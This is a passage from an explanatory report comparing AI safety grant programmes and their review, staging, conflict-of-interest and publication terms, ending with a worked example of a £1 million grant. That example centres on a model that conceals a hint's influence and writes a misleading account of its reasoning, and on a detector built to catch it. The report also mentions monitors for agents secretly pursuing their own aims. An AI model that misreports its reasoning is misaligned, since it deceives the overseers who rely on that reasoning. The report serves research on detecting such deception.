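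Advisers have ties to the funders as well. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University also advises the project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies him as an OpenAI board member, and Schmidt Sciences (2025) named him as one of its grantees when it announced that it was joining the fund. It had supported Bengio's safety research too. Prominent people in a small field will often have worked with, or taken money from, several of its funders. Excluding all of them would leave a fund short of expert advice, so it is more important to know which advisers withdraw from which decisions.

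### Paid a month at a time

The Alignment Project pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. DSIT's published template agreement for projects funded by the UK government matches each month's payment to named deliverables. DSIT pays only if it is satisfied that the grantee has done the month's work and has already paid for it. The Treasury must also approve the grant before the first payment, unless DSIT waives that condition. Other funders in the coalition may use different agreements.

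These terms let DSIT withhold money each month, so the grant is formally staged. But a monthly check mostly shows whether the team did what it promised, and four weeks of work will seldom show whether the research is still worth funding. The published procedure has no larger review, such as one after the first year to decide whether to fund the rest of the grant. If a team cannot complete its project, the institute holds a formal review and may stop the funding or ask for some of it back.

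Payment in arrears also means that the grantee has to cover its spending until it is reimbursed. The deception team spends £12,500 a month in its first year. It would claim for the first month about two weeks after that month ended, and DSIT would have up to 30 days to pay after approving the claim. By then, the university could have spent about £31,000 of its own money. A university can cover that, but a three-person non-profit may not be able to. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

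The template also shortens the notice period for termination for convenience from three months to 30 working days, or about six weeks. A university that owes its researchers three months' notice would have to cover the other seven weeks' pay itself. DSIT's freedom to withdraw makes the later months of a grant less certain than they appear in the payment table, though its powers are modest compared with those in OMB's proposed US rule, which has no minimum notice period.

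After the award, the research sponsor usually has a monthly call with the team, and an institute researcher manages the grant. The institute kept sponsors off the panel because people who helped with a proposal may want it to succeed. The same worry applies during the project, because the sponsor who improved the plan may also be the person best placed to notice that it is failing. NIH's cooperative agreements have the same problem.

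#### Permission to publish

Publication terms depend on the funder. UK AISI told applicants that it would settle any restrictions case by case and that they should clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results. Projects with venture capital, which the fund offers to companies in return for shares, may face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information. Grantees own what they invent, but the fund receives a free worldwide licence to use it.

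Some restriction on publication is reasonable in this field, since a paper that explains how to defeat a safeguard could help someone do it. But leaving the terms for the parties to settle later protects researchers less than the Health Effects Institute's rule that it publishes everything. Before starting, the team testing the deception monitor would want to know whether a company could object to publication if the monitor caught three in ten lies from its model and nine in ten from a rival's.

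### The institute's other grants, and the rounds that did not follow

When it announced the first awards, the institute promised to open the next round "this summer", and it also wrote in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* that it expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. On the project's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute now says, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The 700 teams it turned down at the first stage, and the 41 that spent a month improving their proposals with a sponsor, have so far had no second round in which to use what they learned.

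An earlier programme, the Systemic Safety grants, used outside reviewers much more. It offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that increasingly rely on AI. EPSRC, the research council that had funded SPICE, ran the assessment with Innovate UK, the government's agency for business research. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed those 82.

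The institute itself chose the final 20 projects. Its announcement lists the winners without the panel's ranking, so outsiders cannot check how closely the institute followed it. Jack Stilgoe, who had drawn lessons for research governance from the SPICE balloon, co-leads one of the projects, on AI models that work out where a photograph was taken.

Both programmes funded about 7% of applicants, but different people did the initial screening. In the Systemic Safety programme, outside reviewers rejected about 220 applications before the institute made any choice. If three people read each application, each reviewer had about six to read, and could spend far more time on each than a sponsor who had a week to read a large share of 800 forms. The drawback of this method is the effort of recruiting 150 reviewers.

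The Systemic Safety grants were also supposed to lead to larger ones. Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* described about 20 exploratory projects, after which the programme would invite "more substantial proposals". Funding would therefore have been staged, with a new competition for the larger grants. But UK AISI's *Grants* lists the call as closed and the 20 projects as under way, with no call for larger ones. In 2025 the institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants from what it called Phase 1 to apply to the Alignment Project. It may have folded the larger awards into its newer funds or dropped them, but it is unclear from its public pages which happened.

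One of those newer funds, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offering grants of £50,000 to £200,000 through much the same procedure as the Alignment Project. An applicant could expect a first answer within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks revising the proposal with a sponsor, and hear the decision within another four weeks. Payment again follows monthly milestone reports.

### Coefficient Giving

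Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The Manifund digest's higher figure for 2025, $409 million, probably covers a wider range of grants.

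A staff member, the primary grant investigator, examines a proposal and recommends a grant. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. The organisation adopted this structure to keep more decisions close to the grantmakers who know most about each case. It also cut steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its funding standard.

The fastest example it gives is a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

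Coefficient Giving hurries mainly because it thinks AI systems able to transform society may arrive within a few years. It also expects more donors to enter the field, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the new donors' money well. Delay does have drawbacks, as the worked example showed, but a safety method for this year's models would probably lose little value in the few weeks three outside experts would need to read a proposal.

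The 12 days also overstate the difference in speed. The Alignment Project planned to decide eight to ten weeks after its deadline, while Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant took six weeks. Coefficient Giving's greater advantage is that it can start talks in any month. A team that missed the Alignment Project's September 2025 deadline is still waiting for another.

The quality of these decisions is harder to judge. Even two NIH reviewers who score a proposal separately are an unreliable guide, and a colleague who approves an investigator's recommendation has already heard the case for it, so the second opinion probably adds less than an independent one would. Unlike an ordinary NIH reviewer, though, an investigator can question the applicants, ask other researchers about their past work and suggest a different plan. The NIH studies did not test that kind of investigation. Coefficient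 Giving's post does not compare the results of its faster and slower grants, and most of the recent grants are too new for such a comparison.

Suggesting a different plan has become a large part of the staff's job. They encourage organisations they trust to ask for more, including larger budgets for computing and higher salaries. They recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is another of the Alignment Project's advisers. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. That is more than double what the foundation had given Epoch in the previous four years.

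Renewals like Epoch's partly serve as a gate. Before deciding, staff can look at four years of published research, which tells them far more than a panel can learn from a proposal. But the staff reviewing that work may have recommended the earlier grants themselves, and outside reviewers have no formal role in the typical approval process the foundation describes.

#### The $160 million for Resolution

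Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new non-profit that plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, came from UK AISI, where he was a research director, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift.

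Resolution will receive $108 million of the grant as a base, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", in the words of Resolution's announcement. Resolution will also make grants to other researchers from a small budget within the base.

Neither organisation's announcement says who will judge whether Resolution has met these conditions, how many people it must hire, or by when. Coefficient Giving's staff are the most likely judges, because they make its other decisions and it is Resolution's only funder so far.

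The conditions concern Resolution's ability to spend the money, much as a clinical trial's milestones may concern recruitment, but not what the research finds. This has an advantage, because Resolution has warned that all of its research bets could fail, and Manso's model suggests that a funder who wants people to explore should not punish early failure. Researchers who know that the next $52 million does not depend on a quick success can try the harder problem first. But Resolution could also hire 50 excellent people, run short of computing power and qualify for the rest of the money while making no progress on its main ideas. Coefficient Giving's staff might notice and object, but the published conditions would not require them to.

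### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder described here. The Alignment Project has £27 million (about $36 million). Of the two private funds described below, the AI Safety Fund has a little over $10 million in total, and Foresight's programme has about $5 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects its 2026 commitments to be roughly 20 times those three sums combined. A team it turns down can apply elsewhere for a few hundred thousand dollars, but an organisation that needs $50 million may have no other funder to apply to. AI companies also spend heavily on their own safety research, but outsiders cannot apply for that money.

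Several of the main donors have also invested in the companies whose models safety researchers study. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it said that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led the round and that the other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Tallinn helps fund two of the smaller programmes described below, and Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences. People who worried early about the dangers of AI had an obvious reason to invest in a company that promised to take those dangers seriously. The announcement does not show what these investors own now, or that their investments influenced any grant.

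Safety grants may soon depend much more on the value of AI companies. Resolution expects that "an enormous influx of philanthropic capital" may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. The foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, received about a quarter of the company in its October 2025 reorganisation and promised $25 billion for health and for helping society withstand the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving is also planning for an influx, but is unsure how large it will be or when it will come.

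A foundation whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company has a reason to want safe AI, because a disaster could destroy the company. It has less reason to want a study that persuades governments to keep the company's next model off the market. Donors who hold such shares therefore resemble the carmakers that help fund the Health Effects Institute more than they resemble an ordinary charity.

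### Three smaller programmes

#### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. In October 2023, the four companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but when it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

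The fund's second group of grants gave more than $5 million in total to 11 organisations. One of these, Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly pursuing its own aims, a project much like the deception study. The fund chose the 11 from over 100 proposals through what Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls "a rigorous review process". The announcement does not describe the process or name the reviewers.

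The fund asked for these proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was in charge, and the Forum announced the grants in December 2025. The Forum did not say how much of the selection Meridian had completed before the handover. The companies' own organisation now manages the remaining money, which will go to narrow projects on urgent obstacles to safety research.

An outside administrator can keep the companies' employees from seeing applications and reviewers' names, though it works for whoever pays it, so its decisions are not guaranteed to be independent. Now that the Forum runs the fund, a researcher who wants to test its members' models has to apply to a body that those members founded. The Forum could still appoint independent reviewers and follow their advice, and it may already do so. The fund also has philanthropic donors, but no public body that could fill the role EPA has at the Health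 Effects Institute.

#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Tallinn, asks several people, called recommenders, to judge the same applications, and does not average their opinions. In its 2023 round, each recommender estimated how much good every applicant would do with each additional sum. An algorithm then went through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating some money where it would do the most good according to that recommender's estimates. The recommenders discussed the results, voted on which applications to discuss next, and revised their estimates until the last meeting.

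If one recommender thinks the deception study is the best use of the next $200,000 and another thinks it is worthless, an ordinary panel that averages their scores would probably reject it. Under the fund's method, the first recommender can give the study $200,000 on his or her turns while the second supports something else. A project can therefore get funded with one strong advocate, which should help unusual proposals but also makes it easier for a recommender to back a personal favourite.

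The funders decide how much to rely on each recommender, so those they trust more have more influence over the money. In the 2023 round, the funders could also adjust the final amounts, so the recommenders' role was advisory.

#### Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, gives $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year through its AI safety programme. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, with no fixed maximum. In late 2025 the programme covered computer security, automated research and forecasting, the safety of groups of AI agents, and neurotechnology. Staff read each application first, send the strong ones to technical advisers, and aim to decide within eight weeks of a quarterly deadline.

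According to its *Secure AI Grant* page, Foresight Institute may pay for long or expensive projects in instalments and make the later ones depend on progress. Grantees send short reports on their spending and agreed milestones. This is a simple form of staged funding, but most of these grants are small enough that an elaborate review before each instalment would cost more than it saved. The page does not describe who checks progress or how a grantee could challenge the result.

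### The procedures compared

| Programme | Who reviews | Who decides | What is staged | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Institute staff at first, then a panel independent of the sponsors; funders may add their own scores | A selection board | Monthly payments, after milestone reports | Criteria, number of applications, grantees and the government's standard agreement |
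| Systemic Safety grants | More than 150 outside reviewers, then an expert panel | UK AISI | Larger awards were planned for later | Number of applications, the panel's chair and grantees |
| Coefficient Giving | Its own staff | Usually the investigator and one colleague | $52 million of Resolution's grant | Yearly totals, and individual grants with amounts |
| AI Safety Fund | Not described | Not described | Not described | Grantees, project titles and the total awarded |
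| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) | Several recommenders | The funders, after an algorithm combines the recommendations | Not described | The method and the recommended grants |
| Foresight Institute | Its own staff, then technical advisers | Foresight | Later instalments of some longer or larger grants | The procedure, yearly budget and grantees |

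## What would independent review and staged funding have to solve in AI safety?

None of the AI safety programmes described in the last section is known to combine an independent panel with a full review between a first and second funding stage. There is good evidence for most of the six problems below, but the remedies are mostly inferred from other fields because no AI safety funder has published a test of them.

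### Speed, and the shortage of grantmakers

Funders who expect powerful AI within a few years worry that a slow decision will do more harm than a bad one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. He compares that delay to three years in other fields.

Delay can also lose a project altogether. 80,000 Hours' guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers when Coefficient Giving funded them to start an organisation. One of the foundation's staff thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if it had moved more slowly. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

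The usual model for quick funding is Fast Grants, a private programme that paid for COVID-19 research. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), by the programme's founders Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu, reports a survey of grantees. Of those who replied, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. But grantees have reason to speak well of their funder, and the 64% figure may reflect the money more than the speed, since a slower grant might have made many of the same projects possible.

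A better argument for speed is that grantmakers are scarce. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing that stops it from doing more. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, told potential recruits that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, he expects the money to sit in an account for another year. Assuming 220 working days a year, that is $136,000 to $455,000 a day. A grantmaker who spent two days organising a panel would delay about $270,000 to $910,000 of other grants.

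That calculation assumes the grantmaker does the organising. NIH gives the job to a separate review officer, who needs to be good at recruiting reviewers and keeping to a timetable but doesn't need to spot promising founders. An AI safety funder could do the same and pay outside experts so that it has more people to judge proposals. It would still need grantmakers for work that a panel can't do, such as noticing that a needed organisation doesn't exist and persuading someone to start it.

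The case for outside review is that quick decisions among people who know one another leave ideas with too little scrutiny, as Transformer argues. A three-week review equals about 3% of the length of a two-year project, which seems a modest delay for a large grant. The funder could release the first month's money immediately so that the team can start hiring during the review. If the reviewers rejected the project, the funder would lose that money.

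### A small pool of experts with many ties

AI safety researchers often work, live and socialise with the people who fund them or build the models they study. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations in the same philanthropic circle.

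Money from company shares will add to these ties. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledges would total about $38 billion if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation. Some of the possible recipients check Anthropic's safety claims. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

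Close ties do help reviewers, because someone who has worked with an applicant knows things that aren't in the proposal. Transformer's sources also thought that people generally handled these conflicts in good faith. But people in a small circle can all make the same mistake. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, kept reinventing existing methods. A panel that included one of those researchers would probably have noticed the repetition.

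Coefficient Giving already has conflict-of-interest rules for its own staff. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, published before the foundation changed its name, requires grantmakers to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, among others, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each serious conflict. The grantmaker may have to tell whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. The policy covers close friendships, which NIH's rules on relatives and professional associates can miss.

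A panel could use the same graded approach, but it should apply the rules to each application separately. Suppose an expert has a one in ten chance of a serious tie to any given applicant. In a round with 50 applicants, the expert has about a 0.5% chance of having no serious ties, if the ties are independent. A funder that required reviewers to have no such ties would find almost nobody, but it could still run a panel if reviewers withdrew only from decisions on applicants they had serious ties to, which would be about five each on average.

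An expert who owns shares in an AI company has an interest in almost any study that could lead to regulation of its models, so withdrawing from a few decisions isn't enough. That expert could advise the panel in writing but should not vote. The panel can fill the seat with a statistician, a security specialist or a psychologist, who will know less about AI safety but also have fewer friends in the field.

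### Milestones that go out of date

A target that looks ambitious at the start of a grant may be trivial by the time anyone checks it. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best like-for-like score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Suppose a funder had agreed in March to pay for a second stage if a team's new method got a model to 10%. By September, a commercial model could pass that mark without the method, so passing it would not show whether the method worked.

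AI progress can also overtake a whole competition. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, planned staged funding for part of its £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams would get 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals, and one organisation would then receive £18 million. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications for the large grant closed.

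David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to expect ordinary AI models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the teams, and the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. If Dalrymple's forecast was right, ARIA avoided wasting £18 million. But any team that had spent months on a proposal lost its chance to have it judged, and ARIA's account mentions no advice from outside the agency.

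The argument for fixed milestones is that a team allowed to rewrite its targets whenever the field moves will never miss one. A funder can keep the test fixed and let the model change. For example, the team could promise to beat a named rival method on "the strongest open-weight model available on the first day of month five" (an open-weight model is one anyone can download and run). At the gate, reviewers should also ask whether the research question still matters before they look at the results. Both suggestions are inferences from the ARC and ARIA cases.

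Shorter stages are another answer. In ARIA's newer call on cybersecurity, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break what they build. But short cycles may encourage people to rush. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants would change their work. Longer grants made only tenured researchers more willing to take risks, but both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. People may act differently when the grant is real, but the result is a reason not to set a funding gate every eight weeks.

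### Targets that reward a good score

In most of machine learning, a new method has to outperform existing ones on a benchmark, a standard test with a score. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability research lacks this discipline because it has no clear signals of success or agreed standards, and urges researchers to show that their methods are useful in practice. This lack of discipline is the best argument for numerical targets in AI safety, because without them a funder may mistake a well-written report for progress.

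But a team whose jobs depend on a score will be tempted to tune its method to the test, and it has little reason to report that the method doesn't work. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and attributes this to rejection by journals, the time it takes to write them up, the lack of citations and funders' preference for good news.

Negative results can save other researchers years of work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. In a report listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the team announced negative results on practical tasks and said it would give the technique lower priority. A funder with ten proposals to extend sparse autoencoders would want to read that report before choosing among them.

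There are several proposals for getting such results published:

- Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, suggest that funders support study plans that a journal has already accepted as Registered Reports. They concede that this suits research that ends in a paper better than work that ends in software, and that large projects may not fit into one plan.
- *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes something similar for AI safety, with a journal that welcomes negative results.
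- Ellis (2025), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wants the US government to require every grant to end in either a paper in a journal that accepts null results or a public account of the hypothesis, method and results.

These rules apply at the end of a project, when the team no longer needs the next instalment. At a gate, the funder can use a milestone that the team can meet even with a negative result, like the one suggested earlier for the deception study.

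A careless team could then get credit for failing, since a method may seem not to work because of a programming error. The funder can guard against this by first asking the team to reproduce a known result with the same equipment and code. If the team can do that and its own method still fails, the failure is probably real. The team has then met its milestone, although the funder can still decline to pay for further work on the method.

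### Access that a company can withdraw

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not easily screen its users, so it took both models offline for everyone, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script was monitoring access, lost Fable 5 at 6.59 p.m. Pacific time. Any team running an experiment on the model would have had to stop.

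Researchers may also keep their access but get a worse model. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a critical article, says Anthropic at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers for users who seemed to be researching language models, and agreed to tell users when it did this only after they protested. Fortune (2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Secret weakening could be worse for a safety team than losing access, because the team might publish measurements of a model that ordinary users never see.

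Even a government institute can lose access to unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which was released in September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to hold back further models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

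A company can't realistically guarantee access under all circumstances, because it may have to obey a government order or restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous. A contract can still say what access the team should get and what happens if that access ends. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access into how much of the model testers can use, what information they get about it, and how long they have. A grant agreement could specify all three and name a fixed version of the model.

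The funder should also agree to record a milestone the team could not attempt as untested rather than missed, and to extend the deadline by the days lost. The team can ask the model the same hundred questions every week, since a sudden change in the answers would suggest that someone had altered it. The team can also repeat the main experiment on a downloaded open-weight model, which nobody can take back, though that model may not behave like the one the team most wants to understand.

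### Results too dangerous to publish

Some AI safety results, such as a way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to share even with reviewers. At least one member of a review panel needs the full details for the panel to judge the work, but giving them to every member raises the risk of a leak.

But organizations can also cite danger to hide something embarrassing. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed the company's papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. Secret evidence is also hard to challenge. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw behind the June order, and that other companies' models could do the same things. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic or the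 government was right.

ARIA dealt with part of this problem by telling applicants for the £18 million grant that it would judge their plans for governance and security as well as their research (ARIA, 2025). A safety panel could similarly require each team to say who will see dangerous results, where it will store them and who decides what to publish.

The panel could choose two members, acceptable to both the funder and the team, to read the sensitive material in confidence. They would tell the others whether the team had met its milestone and publish a short statement of the question, the general result and the reason for withholding the rest. They would set a date, perhaps a year later, to reconsider withholding it, because a flaw may no longer be dangerous once a company has fixed it. The drawback of this arrangement is that two readers are less reliable than five.

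### A worked grant of £1 million

The following hypothetical grant uses all these remedies. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Suppose a model gets a maths question with a note saying a professor favours answer B. It chooses B and writes out a calculation that never mentions the professor. Without the note, it nearly always chooses C. The note evidently changed the answer, so the model misreported its reasoning.

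A university team wants £1 million over two years from a foundation to build a detector that examines the model's internal activity and flags such cases. The foundation's review panel has two interpretability researchers, a statistician, a security specialist and a psychologist who studies how people explain their own choices. One of the interpretability researchers wrote a paper with the team's leader two years ago, so she or he withdraws and the other four decide.

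#### The panel's conditions

The panel likes the idea but would refuse the plan as it stands. It approves the project on four conditions:

1. The team adds two open-weight models to the commercial model in its plan, so that no company can end the study.
2. It compares the detector with a cheap rival, a second AI model that reads only the written reasoning. If the rival works equally well, nobody needs the detector.
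3. An outside group prepares the final test and keeps it secret until the detector is finished.
4. The team promises to publish whatever it finds. Two named security reviewers have 30 days to hold back details that would help someone evade the detector.

The team has 30 days to revise its plan. Programme staff can check most of the changes, but the statistician checks the comparison with the rival.

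#### Three milestones

The first stage lasts six months and costs £200,000. The team has to meet these milestones:

| End of month | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Two | Reproduce the published result of an earlier detector to within five percentage points |
| Four | Measure the new detector's lead over the cheap rival to within eight percentage points, using 300 misreports from the secret test |
| Five | Catch at least half of 200 misreports by the strongest open-weight model available on the first day of that month |

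In both later tests, the detector and the rival may each wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest answers.

A clear negative result satisfies the month-four milestone. The panel says in advance that a lead of 15 points would justify the second stage. If the detector leads by three points, with a margin of error of eight, its true lead is very probably below 15, and the team has shown that the method is not worth another £800,000. A test of 300 cases is large enough to show this, because the margin of error is about eight points even if the two methods disagree on half the cases.

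#### The revised design

The team reproduces the earlier result on time. In month four, its detector catches 204 of the 300 misreports and the rival detector catches 135, a lead of 23 percentage points. But on the new model in month five, the team's detector catches only 76 of 200, short of the 100 it needed.

The team looks at the failures and finds that the detector caught 46 of 80 misreports in short tasks but only 30 of 120 in long ones, where the model writes thousands of words between reading the note and answering. The team originally planned to spend the second stage extending the detector to ten models. It now proposes to use four and spend the money saved on long tasks. It will also adjust the detector to each new model with 100 practice examples, which anyone using the detector for real work could also do.

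#### The decision at the gate

The statistician from the first panel and two newcomers decide. Programme staff prepare the file but don't vote. The foundation has agreed to follow the decision unless the team has broken the grant's terms, and it has set aside the £800,000 so that the money can't run out in the meantime.

The team submits its results and revised design at the end of month five, and the reviewers have 21 days to decide. They first ask whether the question still matters. It does, because models still write out their reasoning and companies still rely on it to check them. The reviewers then approve the revised design on condition that the team publishes the month-five failure alongside the month-four success. If the commercial model had become unavailable in month three, they would have judged the project on the two open-weight models and treated the missing result as untested.

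The team's salaries cost £25,000 a month. As soon as the team submits its results, the foundation releases three months' pay, £75,000, from the £800,000 for the second stage. If the project stops, the foundation will have spent £275,000 and kept £725,000 for something else. For each month that the decision is late, the foundation pays the team another £25,000 on top of the grant.

If each reviewer works for two days at £500 a day, the original panel and the gate together cost £8,000 in fees, or 0.8% of the grant.

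#### If an AI company pays

Suppose the money comes from the company that makes the commercial model in the study. It has an obvious interest in the result. If the detector works, it may reveal that the company's model often misreports its reasoning. The company could also welcome a failure, for example if a government were thinking of making such detectors compulsory. Some of the terms therefore have to change:

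| | A foundation pays | An AI company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The foundation holds the second-stage funds | An outside trustee holds the full £1 million from the start |
| Reviewers | Programme staff invite them | An outside body chooses them, and none may work for the company or own its shares |
| Gate | The foundation may stop a team that breaks the terms | The reviewers' decision binds the company, and they also judge any claim that the team broke the terms |
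| Access | The team uses what the company sells to the public | The company provides a fixed version of its model, with its internal activity and unedited reasoning |
| Publication | Security reviewers may withhold dangerous details | The company may warn those reviewers of a danger but can't delay the paper itself |

The trustee should not return unspent money to the company. Otherwise, if the gate stopped the project, the company would get back £725,000 even if it had helped cause the failure by providing the model late. The trustee could instead give the money to another safety project that the same outside body chooses.

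The one large advantage of company funding is that the company can give researchers access to the internal activity of the model that people actually use. Outsiders usually can't see inside a commercial model, so the foundation's team could study internal activity only in the open-weight models. But even with all these safeguards, the company has chosen the question, and a panel that judges only this proposal cannot correct for that choice.

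### Grants for which this is too heavy

The same £8,000 in reviewers' fees would take up 40% of a £20,000 grant. The applicants' time probably costs even more. Bornmann and Schweiger cite an estimate that applicants bear about 85% of the cost of competitive grants, and that decision-making accounts for 10%. On those figures, applying costs £8.50 for every £1 spent on deciding, so a funder of small grants would save more by shortening the application form than by dropping a reviewer.

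Urgent grants pose a different problem because a team that wants to examine an AI system after an accident may have only days before the company changes it. Fast Grants is the obvious precedent. Its application form took half an hour or less, and it promised a decision within 48 hours, although a later round allowed more time for review, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*.

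For a £20,000 grant, a funder could ask for a one-page application and send it to one outside reader with no ties to the applicant. The reader would have two days to point out any serious faults before a staff member decided. The team would get all the money at once, but the team would still have to declare its interests, say in advance what it will report if the method fails, and let the funder publish the grant. Once a year, an outside panel could read a random tenth of the finished projects and tell the staff where their judgement had been poor.

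If an urgent project needs £500,000, the funder can pay for the first two months on these terms and send the rest of the plan to a panel while the team works. The accident investigators could then save their records this week, and the panel could decide later whether a two-year study should follow.

Some large grants don't suit a six-month gate either. A mathematician may have nothing to measure after six months, and reviewers at a new organisation's first gate can judge little except its hiring. Such grants need a longer first stage and a review of what the team has learned. A team with an excellent record and a plan that will probably work may need no gate at all, as the earlier calculation showed. The funder should still ask an outsider to read the plan, because the staff who most admire the team are the least likely to notice a fault in the plan.
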